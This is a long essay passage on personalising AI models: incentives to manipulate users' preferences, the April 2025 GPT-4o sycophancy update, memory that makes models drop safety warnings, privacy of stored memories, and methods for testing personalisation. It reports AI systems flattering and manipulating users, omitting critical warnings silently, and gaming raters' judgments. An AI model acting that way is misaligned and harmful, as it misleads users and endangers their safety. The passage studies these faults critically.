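One rule is to add up how satisfied she feels each week, at the time. Ten weeks of encouragement total 20 and ten weeks of reassurance total −3 + 9 × 4 = 33, so an assistant following this rule talks her out of cooking. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks roughly follow it. They prove that when a person has two possible reward functions and the change between them can't be reversed, the rule favours causing the change whenever it raises the best long-run average reward and the system plans far enough ahead. Here the average rises from 2 to 4, and four weeks is far enough.

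Planning only a week ahead would remove the incentive in Ana's case, but it would create others. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and erodes the user's trust later, so a recommender that plans only a short time ahead chooses it.

If the assistant serves Ana's later self, it judges all ten weeks by her views at the end. Reassurance scores 40 and encouragement 20. Reassurance scores higher even over a single week, 4 to 2, because it also shapes the views Ana uses to rate it. This rule rewards manipulation more than any other.

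An assistant that serves her present self would keep encouraging her, or try to win her back, even after she had changed her mind for a good reason. This option looks safer because encouragement scores 20 and reassurance −30, but Gârbacea lists this kind of lock-in among the dangers of personalisation. Carroll and colleagues adapt a second problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

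The assistant could try to satisfy both by acting only if every self Ana might become would prefer the result to having no assistant. Under this rule, it could warn her about a cancelled train. But it would have to stay silent about cooking, even though she asked for help, because no mixture of encouragement and reassurance meets the condition.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, and each fails in some way. A rule that judges by how she would have changed without the assistant gives up the chance to help her change for the better. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self as authoritative, but somebody has to choose which self gets that authority.

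A good influence could also produce the same numbers. If Ana's plan to cook came from an anxious diet, a kind friend might reassure her. A formula that contains only her ratings can't distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort from the fact that people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

They acknowledge that their reward functions cannot directly rate the change from one self to another, but Ana can rate it herself. She may be happy for the assistant to change her mind by showing her what takeaway costs, but not by soothing her. If the assistant asks her beforehand which kinds of persuasion she accepts, it at least has an answer from someone it hasn't yet persuaded.

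### The flattering update of April 2025

Carroll and colleagues point out that developers who ask people to rate an answer after reading it are doing something close to serving the later self. By then, the answer may already have won the rater over, for example through flattery.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

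*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It also found that memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

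The thumbs-up ratings were evidence of what people liked at the time, so estimating those ratings more accurately would not have prevented the problem. A system that learned only from Ana's ratings would be more vulnerable because it would have no other signal to correct it. PRISM-X has since measured sycophancy after fine-tuning. Suppose Ana plans a trip with a 35-minute connection and the assistant praises her efficiency. She gives the answer five stars on Monday, then misses the connection on Friday. A rating that the assistant requests after the trip is better evidence of whether the answer helped her than the one she gave before it.

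### Warnings that a preference for brevity removes

Ana can at least see flattery and question it. She can't question a warning that the assistant has left out.

In Cahyono's tests, a stored preference for short answers made all five models omit critical information more often. When the user had stated the preference, 78–96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. One user, whose memory file mentions a portable generator and an attached garage, asks where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. With no stored preference, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 333 words and began by warning against running the generator indoors or in the garage, because of carbon monoxide. With the preference, it wrote 23 words. It recommended a covered porch at least 20 feet from the house, though few porches are that far away, and didn't mention carbon monoxide.

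The model can also infer a preference that the user never stated. In another version, the user remarks during an unrelated chat that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. The models turned this into a general note about the user in 78–100% of cases. Four of the five then omitted critical information from later answers 5–14 percentage points more often, again mostly with no mention of the omission. This evidence is weaker because part of the increase came from having an earlier chat in memory. Compared with the same chat without the remark, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 8 points.

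Cahyono did not show that anyone came to harm. GPT-6 Luna simulated the user and made a plan from each answer, and 20–23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed whether or not the memory held a preference like these. However, a person in a power cut may lack the knowledge that a capable model can use to fill gaps in the answers. The five models were inexpensive, and no subject expert checked the questions.

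A one-line warning takes Ana three seconds to read, so by the act-or-ask calculation, the assistant should omit the warning only if it is almost certain that she doesn't need it. This rule is better than recording a scope with the preference, such as "everyday questions", which would not have helped here because a question about keeping a generator dry sounds like an everyday one.

### Other people, and bounds on personalisation

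Even a perfect estimate of what Ana wants would not settle what her assistant may do for her. Meta advertises that Muse remembers a user's friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations. Ana's friend Marta benefits if the assistant knows about her allergy, but she never agreed to let it record her health information. Muse can also help a user get more for a used car, and the buyer pays the difference. Hard bargaining may be fair, but hiding from the buyer that the car was in an accident isn't, however much Ana would gain. An assistant that maximises Ana's utility considers Marta and the buyer only as far as Ana cares about them, so something other than her preferences has to protect them.

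Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and Hale proposed in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) that governments set restrictions nobody can switch off, companies add rules for their own products, and users tailor whatever remains. Under this scheme, the law would stop Ana's assistant from buying prescription drugs without a prescription, its developer might forbid it from lying to third parties, and she would choose its tone and the length of its answers.

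Style and accuracy overlap, so the user may control some parts of an answer but not others. The user may choose the length of the generator answer, but the company's rules should protect the carbon monoxide warning. Companies also have their own interests. A company that earned commission on flights could write a rule that favours its partners and present it as a quality standard. Users and regulators would need to see the company's rules to notice this.

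### Inspecting, correcting and deleting what the assistant inferred

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. Their histories contained 2,050 memory entries. Only 4% of the entries followed a message with an explicit request, such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT saved the other 96% without a request that the researchers could detect.

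Psychological information appeared in 52% of the entries, most often as a desire, a category that includes preferences and goals. Personal data, as European law defines it, appeared in 28%, and specially protected data, such as health information, appeared in 7%. Health information was in the memories of 35% of participants. OpenAI's policy is not to save sensitive details unless the user asks. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on personal data.

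Dash and colleagues conclude that most entries represent the conversations faithfully, and report that 84% are directly grounded in what users wrote. That figure comes from matching an entry's words against the user's messages and earlier entries, so a false entry can count as grounded if it reuses those words. GPT-4o's judgement of whether each entry followed from the history is a better guide. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the last group may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That is probably true, but the user could have been choosing music for a friend's party.

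Users can review, change or delete such entries. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) quotes ChatGPT's April 2025 notice to users: "Want to change what it knows about you? Just ask." Muse has a similar "forget" command. But Ana will rarely look for an entry that she doesn't know exists. The assistant should therefore tell her when it acts on an inferred preference. For example, it could write "I chose the late flight because you usually take the cheapest" above the button that confirms the purchase, so that she can correct the inference before she buys the ticket.

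Deleting an entry may not delete everything the assistant learned from it. If the developer has also trained a user vector on Ana's choices, the preference remains in that vector. If the assistant keeps the old conversations, it can infer the preference again unless it also records that she rejected it. The entry may also have been copied to another assistant. In March 2026, Google released a tool that imports memories from other assistants into Gemini. This lets Ana change assistants without starting again, but a correction she makes in one will not reach the other.

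Dash and colleagues also tried to prevent unwanted inferences. They trained models to reword a message before the user sends it, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the rewordings kept the sensitive fact from being attributed to the user. If Ana had reworded her question about the cold remedy this way, she could still have got a good answer. But when she later asked which painkiller to buy, the assistant would not have known that she takes blood-pressure tablets.

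## Testing whether the system has learned the person

After three months, Ana's assistant has stored a profile of her, a short user vector, and several hundred of her choices. She says it understands her, but this is weak evidence. People sometimes prefer one summary of themselves even when it predicts their choices no better than another, and they tend to like answers that flatter them. To find out what the assistant has learned, its developers have to compare its predictions with choices of hers that it was not given.

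### A test for one person

The developers can fit the assistant to Ana's choices from September to November and have it predict her choices in December. If they instead hold back a random fifth of all her choices, which is easier, choices from the same conversation will often end up in both the training and test sets, and the assistant can score well by recognising the conversation.

The assistant's accuracy means little without a comparison. If it predicts 75% of the December choices and a pooled model predicts 74%, the assistant has learned almost nothing about Ana in particular. The pooled model has to be strong, because a weak one makes any personal model look good. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, improving the pooled model helped more than any personal information did. The developers can also replace Ana's profile with her brother's. If the assistant still predicts her choices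 as well, its lead over the pooled model doesn't come from knowing her.

No system can reach 100%, because Ana doesn't always agree with herself. Suppose the developers repeat some questions after two weeks and she gives the same answer 82% of the time. If all the questions are equally hard for her, and she picks the option she prefers with probability q, her two answers match with probability

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.82

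which gives q = 0.9. A system that knew her preferences perfectly would then predict 90% of her answers, more than the 82% it would get by copying her earlier ones. But suppose instead that she always answers 64% of the questions the same way and picks at random on the rest. She still agrees with herself 82% of the time, and now no system can predict more than 82%. The ceiling lies somewhere between the two figures. If the pooled model scores 70% and the personal one 75%, the personal model has closed between 25% and 42% of the gap to the ceiling.

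Detecting a small gain takes many test choices. Suppose the two models make the same prediction on 80 of 100 choices, and the personal model is right on 13 of the other 20. It scores 6 percentage points higher overall, but random guessing would do at least as well on those 20 choices 13% of the time. With 400 test choices in the same proportions, that chance falls to about 0.5%.

The effect of answer length needs a separate check, because raters usually prefer longer answers. It is better to report results for all pairs of answers as well as for only those of similar length, because the second result alone would hide what the assistant had learned about Ana's real preference on length. It also helps to compare the personal model with a pooled model that writes long answers for everybody. The personal model should do better among users who like short answers.

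### Four models, two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personal models on the people whose ratings had trained them. Of the 1,500 PRISM participants, 530 from 52 countries came back for a session of about 52 minutes in September 2025, nearly two years after the original study. Each compared four models without knowing which was which. Three were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and the fourth was either that model or a larger Llama with 70 billion parameters.

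| Model | What it had to go on | Chosen first | Rating compared with generic, in points out of 100 | Weekly price people would pay, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fine-tuning | All PRISM ratings, plus ten learned tokens for this participant | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | All PRISM ratings, as if from one person | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | No PRISM data | 22.0% | – | – |
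| Personal prompting | A description of the participant in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Participants wrote an opening message, saw four answers and chose a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. They did this four times: on any subject, on their values, on something controversial and on their emotional wellbeing. The fine-tuned models kept their advantage on emotional wellbeing, even though that subject was not in the PRISM data.

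Individual fine-tuning beat pooled fine-tuning by 1.46 points out of 100, so about three quarters of its gain over the generic model came from training on everyone's ratings. In trials where one of the two fine-tuned models won the first choice, the individual one won 53% of the time, a lead that fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. After the longer conversations, there was no detectable difference in how often people ranked each model first, but there was still one in their ratings, which used a finer scale.

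The pooled model may already have been somewhat personalized, because people with different tastes also ask different questions, and a model can learn what sort of answer suits the people who usually ask each one. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the small gap. The individual model also had little data to learn from, since PRISM holds only a few conversations per person.

Participants also chose the opening answer that felt most personalised, and their choices ranked the models in the same order. The generic model, which had no information about them, felt more personal than models that had just been given a description of them. In 79.4% of trials, the answer that felt most personal was also the one the participant liked best. Ana's remark that her assistant understands her may show only that she likes its answers.

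### What raised the ratings

First answers averaged 355 characters from the fine-tuned models, 306 from the generic model and 262 from the prompted models. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of an answer being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, the fine-tuned models' extra 49 characters would alone multiply their odds by 1.25 compared with the generic model. The actual figures were 1.46 for individual fine-tuning and 1.31 for pooled fine-tuning. The prompted models' answers were 44 characters shorter than the generic model's, which would multiply their odds by 0.82, and the actual figure was 0.80.

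This calculation is rough, but the researchers got a consistent result when they adjusted for length. Individual fine-tuning kept a significant lead over the generic model, pooled fine-tuning's lead shrank more, and the prompted models no longer had a detectable disadvantage in choices and rankings. So the prompted models probably lost mainly because they wrote less.

Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, by 0.50 points when GPT-5.4 scored the conversations on a ten-point scale. They behaved more like a friend, for instance by claiming shared experiences (up 0.63), and their answers became more specific (up 0.46). All three traits went with higher ratings from participants, even at equal length. Each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, so the half-point rise corresponds to about 1.1 rating points, nearly as much as the benefit of individual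 over pooled fine-tuning. The rise is an average over both fine-tuned models, so it can't explain the gap between them. But a developer who looked only at ratings could easily mistake a more flattering model for a better-informed one.

### What people said, did and accepted

Two years after participants wrote statements in 2023 about how an AI system should behave, they saw those statements again, and 92.0% agreed that they still reflected what they wanted. Over the same period, the share who used chatbots daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. People easily agree with their own words, however, and 46.8% of participants edited their statements when they could, though mostly lightly. The result is a good reason to keep a user's general statements for a long time, but it doesn't establish that her choices between particular answers are equally stable.

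People's behaviour was a poor guide to which model they said they preferred. Ana, for example, may write most to an assistant that has misunderstood her. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model people wrote to first after reading the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each. The top model by these measures matched the top model by people's explicit judgments only about 30–39% of the time, when random picks from four models would match 25% of the time. Ratings and prices agreed with each other 72.3% of the time.

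People also cared how a system learned about them. They rated the acceptability of methods using active input, such as their ratings or stated preferences, at 74.2 out of 100, and passive methods at 52.5. Inferences from physiological responses or psychological characteristics were the least acceptable. Chat history was in the middle because people found it useful but felt it gave them less control.

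### A fitted model predicts larger gains

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimate a much larger benefit from knowing the user. They fitted a choice model to 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The choice model lets users differ in how much weight they give to an answer's accuracy, its style and which language model wrote it. The researchers then drew 1,000 simulated users from the fitted distribution of weights and calculated which answers each would prefer.

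Every system was tested against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of ten models for the average user. A system that sees all ten models' answers to a prompt and picks the one the average user would like best has a predicted win rate of 54% against Gemini. If the system also knows the individual user's weights, the rate rises to 65%. A system that has to learn the weights closes 29% of the gap in utility between those two systems after 10 comparisons and 58% after 40. Its win rate after 40 comparisons is 60%.

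Telling a single model what the user likes worked about as well. Fradkin and colleagues turned each simulated user's strongest style preferences into at most four plain instructions, such as a request for concise answers or for tables. Gemini 2.5 Pro with these instructions won 68% of the time. In the swap test, they scored the same answers by a different user's tastes and the average gain disappeared, so the instructions had fitted the answers to the particular user rather than just improving them for everyone.

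Links account for 42% of the gain from the instructions. If links were worth nothing, the win rate would be 61% instead of 68%. The fitted model gives a link the same value whether or not it works.

### Where the individual tastes came from

The study estimated the spread of tastes from patterns across separate votes, without following anyone from one choice to the next. Arena links only some votes to the same visitor, mostly within one sitting, and the estimate does not use those links.

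For a user with average tastes, an answer with a table beats an otherwise identical answer without one 54% of the time. This could be because everybody is nearly indifferent to tables, or because some people love them and others dislike them strongly. The choice model distinguishes these possibilities using pairs in which one answer is much better in other ways. If everybody is nearly indifferent, adding a table to the worse answer will hardly ever make people choose it, but if some people love tables, it will do so more often. The model also uses how often people reject both answers. From these patterns, Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42% of users prefer answers without tables.

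The method relies on having the right formula for errors. It also can't distinguish a population in which 42% of people always dislike tables from one in which everyone dislikes them 42% of the time. The model accounts for the part of that variation that depends on the prompt, but the rest could be passing mood. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that a user's tastes persist. If Ana wants a table on Monday and none on Tuesday for the same kind of question, she is counted as two people with firm opinions, and 40 of her old choices would help much less than the simulation predicts.

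### Why the two results differ

The win rates of 65% and 54% are both against Gemini, so the closest match to the PRISM-X comparison is how often an answer chosen for the user beats one chosen for the average user. That happens 62% of the time, compared with 53% in PRISM-X.

The lower figure comes from real people, while the higher one, 62%, comes from simulated users who choose by the same formula that the system uses to learn about them. The simulated users therefore have no preferences that the system lacks a weight for. The 62% also assumes that the system knows the weights exactly, whereas the individual model in PRISM-X was based on a few noisy conversations from two years earlier.

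Each PRISM-X model also wrote only one answer, and the fine-tuned ones were small, while the system in the Arena study picks from ten finished answers, mostly by much larger models. Some of its gain comes from having ten answers to pick from, since picking for the user among ten answers by Gemini alone gives about two thirds of the gain. If the system has to assign each user one model before any answers are written, using tastes learned from 40 choices, its win rate against Gemini falls to 53%.

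The studies disagree most sharply about personal prompting, which came last in PRISM-X but won 68% of comparisons in the Arena study. The difference in prompts explains this. About half the PRISM-X participants got a prompt with demographic facts such as age, gender and employment, and the rest got one that also included a profile written by GPT-4o. The Arena prompts contained direct instructions derived from the simulated users' true tastes. A model given "Ana works full time and values honesty" has to guess what she would like, which it doesn't have to do when given "write full answers and spell out the reservations". Within PRISM-X, the richer prompts did better, averaging a rating of 59 against 52 for demographics alone, though individual fine-tuning reached 65. Kirk and colleagues caution that they had not optimised their prompts and that prompting probably works better with the strongest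 models.

PRISM-X is better evidence of what people notice when a small model has a few of their old ratings. The 65% is an estimate of what a platform could gain with large models and a user whose preferences are well known, if tastes persist. A researcher could test both at once by steering a strong model with instructions learned from Ana's choices and having her judge the answers blind.

### Simulated users get the averages right

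Many tests of personalisation replace people with simulated users, which are language models told to play particular people. Kirk and colleagues repeated their whole experiment this way. GPT-4o played each participant, using that person's demographics, stated preferences and description of their values. In one version, it read the person's real conversations and ranked the four models. In another, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

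They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. Four models form six pairs, so

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

Identical rankings score 1, reversed ones −1, and random ones 0 on average.

| Ranking compared with the participant's own | τ | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's ratings, turned into a ranking | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Simulated user, after reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
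| Simulated user, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Random | 0 | 25% |

A τ of 0.22 means that the simulated user and the person put about 61% of pairs in the same order. The 0.57 is a rough ceiling, because it comes from comparing two judgments made in the same session. If participants had ranked the same conversations again a week later, they might have agreed with themselves less.

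Yet the simulated users' average preferences for the four models correlated with real users' averages at 0.98 to 0.99. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average. If 60% of people prefer model A and a simulator picks A at random 60% of the time, it will match the overall split but predict each person's choice correctly only 52% of the time. And in the comparison that matters most here, the simulated users who read the real conversations ranked pooled fine-tuning above individual fine-tuning on average, while real people did the reverse.

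Simulated users also had habits that people lack. Those who held their own conversations ranked the first model in their input as best 44.9% of the time, and the last one 7.2% of the time. People ranked the model in each position as best between 23% and 29% of the time. Simulated users preferred bland policy debates, such as universal basic income, while real participants raised abortion, immigration and recent news. Simulated users also wrote polished prose and praised the assistant. When a person became more sycophantic, the model tended to do the same, but when a simulated user did, the model became less sycophantic. A developer who tested only on simulated users could therefore miss that a real user and the model can make each other increasingly sycophantic.

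GPT-4o is an old model and the descriptions were simple, so newer simulators may do better. But their designers would still have to show this for each person.

Synthetic conversations also make a system look better. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a language model extract facts about users from real and synthetic conversations. Annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts when the conversations were real. More than half of the problem cases were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user is learning French. A small classifier trained on the annotators' labels flagged unsupported facts for revision. In a trial with 250 facts, this raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%.

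### What two benchmarks measure

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify which of two answers suits a particular person. It uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these criteria and one that avoided them. The highest score in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, also by Gemini 3 Flash. The other models tested date from early 2026 or before.

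That score measures almost no knowledge of the person, because the models normally saw only the question and the answers. They could beat chance because many of the criteria are things that most people want. The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general. Annotators rated their helpfulness at 4.30 to 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the others. Even classifiers that used only stylistic features, such as sentence length or the frequency of common words, got 61–65% right.

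Gemini 3 Flash scored 98–99% when given the user's true criteria, so the hard part is working out what the person wants. Adding the user's past questions to the input made standard reward models worse, but using a separate model to first turn those questions into likely criteria recovered the loss and often improved on the original score. The benchmark has one question per user, so it can't measure whether a system gets better as it sees more of a person's choices.

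*Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents JARVIS-Bench, which uses data from real people, whereas HorizonBench uses invented ones. Forty-two participants logged their meals, work, shopping, sleep and leisure for 28 to 44 days. They also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and 54 language models were tested on predicting those answers.

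With four options per question, random guessing scores 25%. The models averaged 34.8% with no information about the person and 47.2% with the full log. Adding a profile raised the average by only 3.5 points. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 55.0% with the log and 73.2% when it also had the profile and a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers.

About half the events in each log are synthetic. A language model wrote them to fill gaps, and planted clues based on the survey answers that the models later had to predict. When the researchers removed these events, the scores of the four models they rechecked fell by between 2 and 11 points with the log, so 55.0% probably overstates what a model could learn from real records. Nobody took the survey twice, but if participants would repeat only 85% of their answers, 73.2% is closer to the highest achievable score than it appears.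 The 34.8% scored without information is also a weak baseline, because a pooled model fitted to the other 41 participants' answers might do better.

JARVIS-Bench also tests whether a model can tell when somebody would want help. Participants had marked 111 of 254 events as moments when they would. The F1 score combines the share of the model's offers that were wanted with the share of wanted moments it caught. Most of the ten models tested, none from the newest generation, scored between 60% and 67% from text, and the best scored 70.5%. An assistant that offered help every time would score 61%, so one with a score in this range could still interrupt Ana constantly.

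### Automatic judges

Since asking Ana about every answer is slow, developers often have a language model judge whether an answer suits her. Zhang, Liu and August compared five such judges with people. Three annotators rated pairs of answers, one generic and one adapted to facts about a user, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference. Their ratings averaged 3.18, and they found 54.6% of the adapted answers no better than the generic ones. The five models' average ratings ranged from 3.41 to 4.02, and their ratings correlated with the human ones at only 0.11 to 0.38.

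Some judges rewarded any visible sign of personalisation, such as the opening "Given your interest in machine learning", though the annotators were indifferent to it. *APM* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model received an instruction to write as if it knew the user well, but no information about any user. A judge's score for personalisation rose by 369%.

The annotators were outsiders too, and their ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.33. A fourth annotator who agreed with them equally well would correlate with their average at about 0.44, and the best judge's correlation, 0.38, was close to that. Part of the problem is that any outsider, human or not, has trouble judging on somebody else's behalf.

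Other studies report far better agreement. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), an automatic judge agreed with the majority of human raters in 90% of comparisons. The raters were nine graduate students who read a user's profile and chose the answer that looked more personalised and useful. In the study by Ma and colleagues, a judge given the user's criteria agreed with annotators on 97.5% of pairs. In both cases, the judge and the raters had a written description to check the answers against. So an automatic judge can probably tell whether a plan for Ana's dinners contains meat, but Ana herself would have to say whether she prefers it to a generic plan.

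### A checklist

1. Hold back Ana's most recent choices, including some on subjects the assistant hasn't dealt with before. To detect a gain of a few points, plan for several hundred.
2. Repeat some questions after a week or two, with the options in a different order, and work out the range in which her ceiling lies.
3. Compare the personal system with the best available pooled model, built on the same language model.
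4. Run it again with another user's profile or user vector. The gain should disappear.
5. Add a version that merely sounds as if it knows her. If she or an automatic judge likes it as much, the test is measuring manner.
6. Report results with and without control for length, and score the answers for flattery and missing warnings.
7. Have Ana judge answers blind and in random order. For bookings, ask her again after the trip.
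8. Use automatic judges to check her written requirements, and compare a sample of their verdicts with hers before relying on them for anything else.
9. Use simulated users to find faults before release, but not to estimate how much real users will gain.
10. Report results for each user as well as the average, and go back to the pooled model for anyone it serves better.
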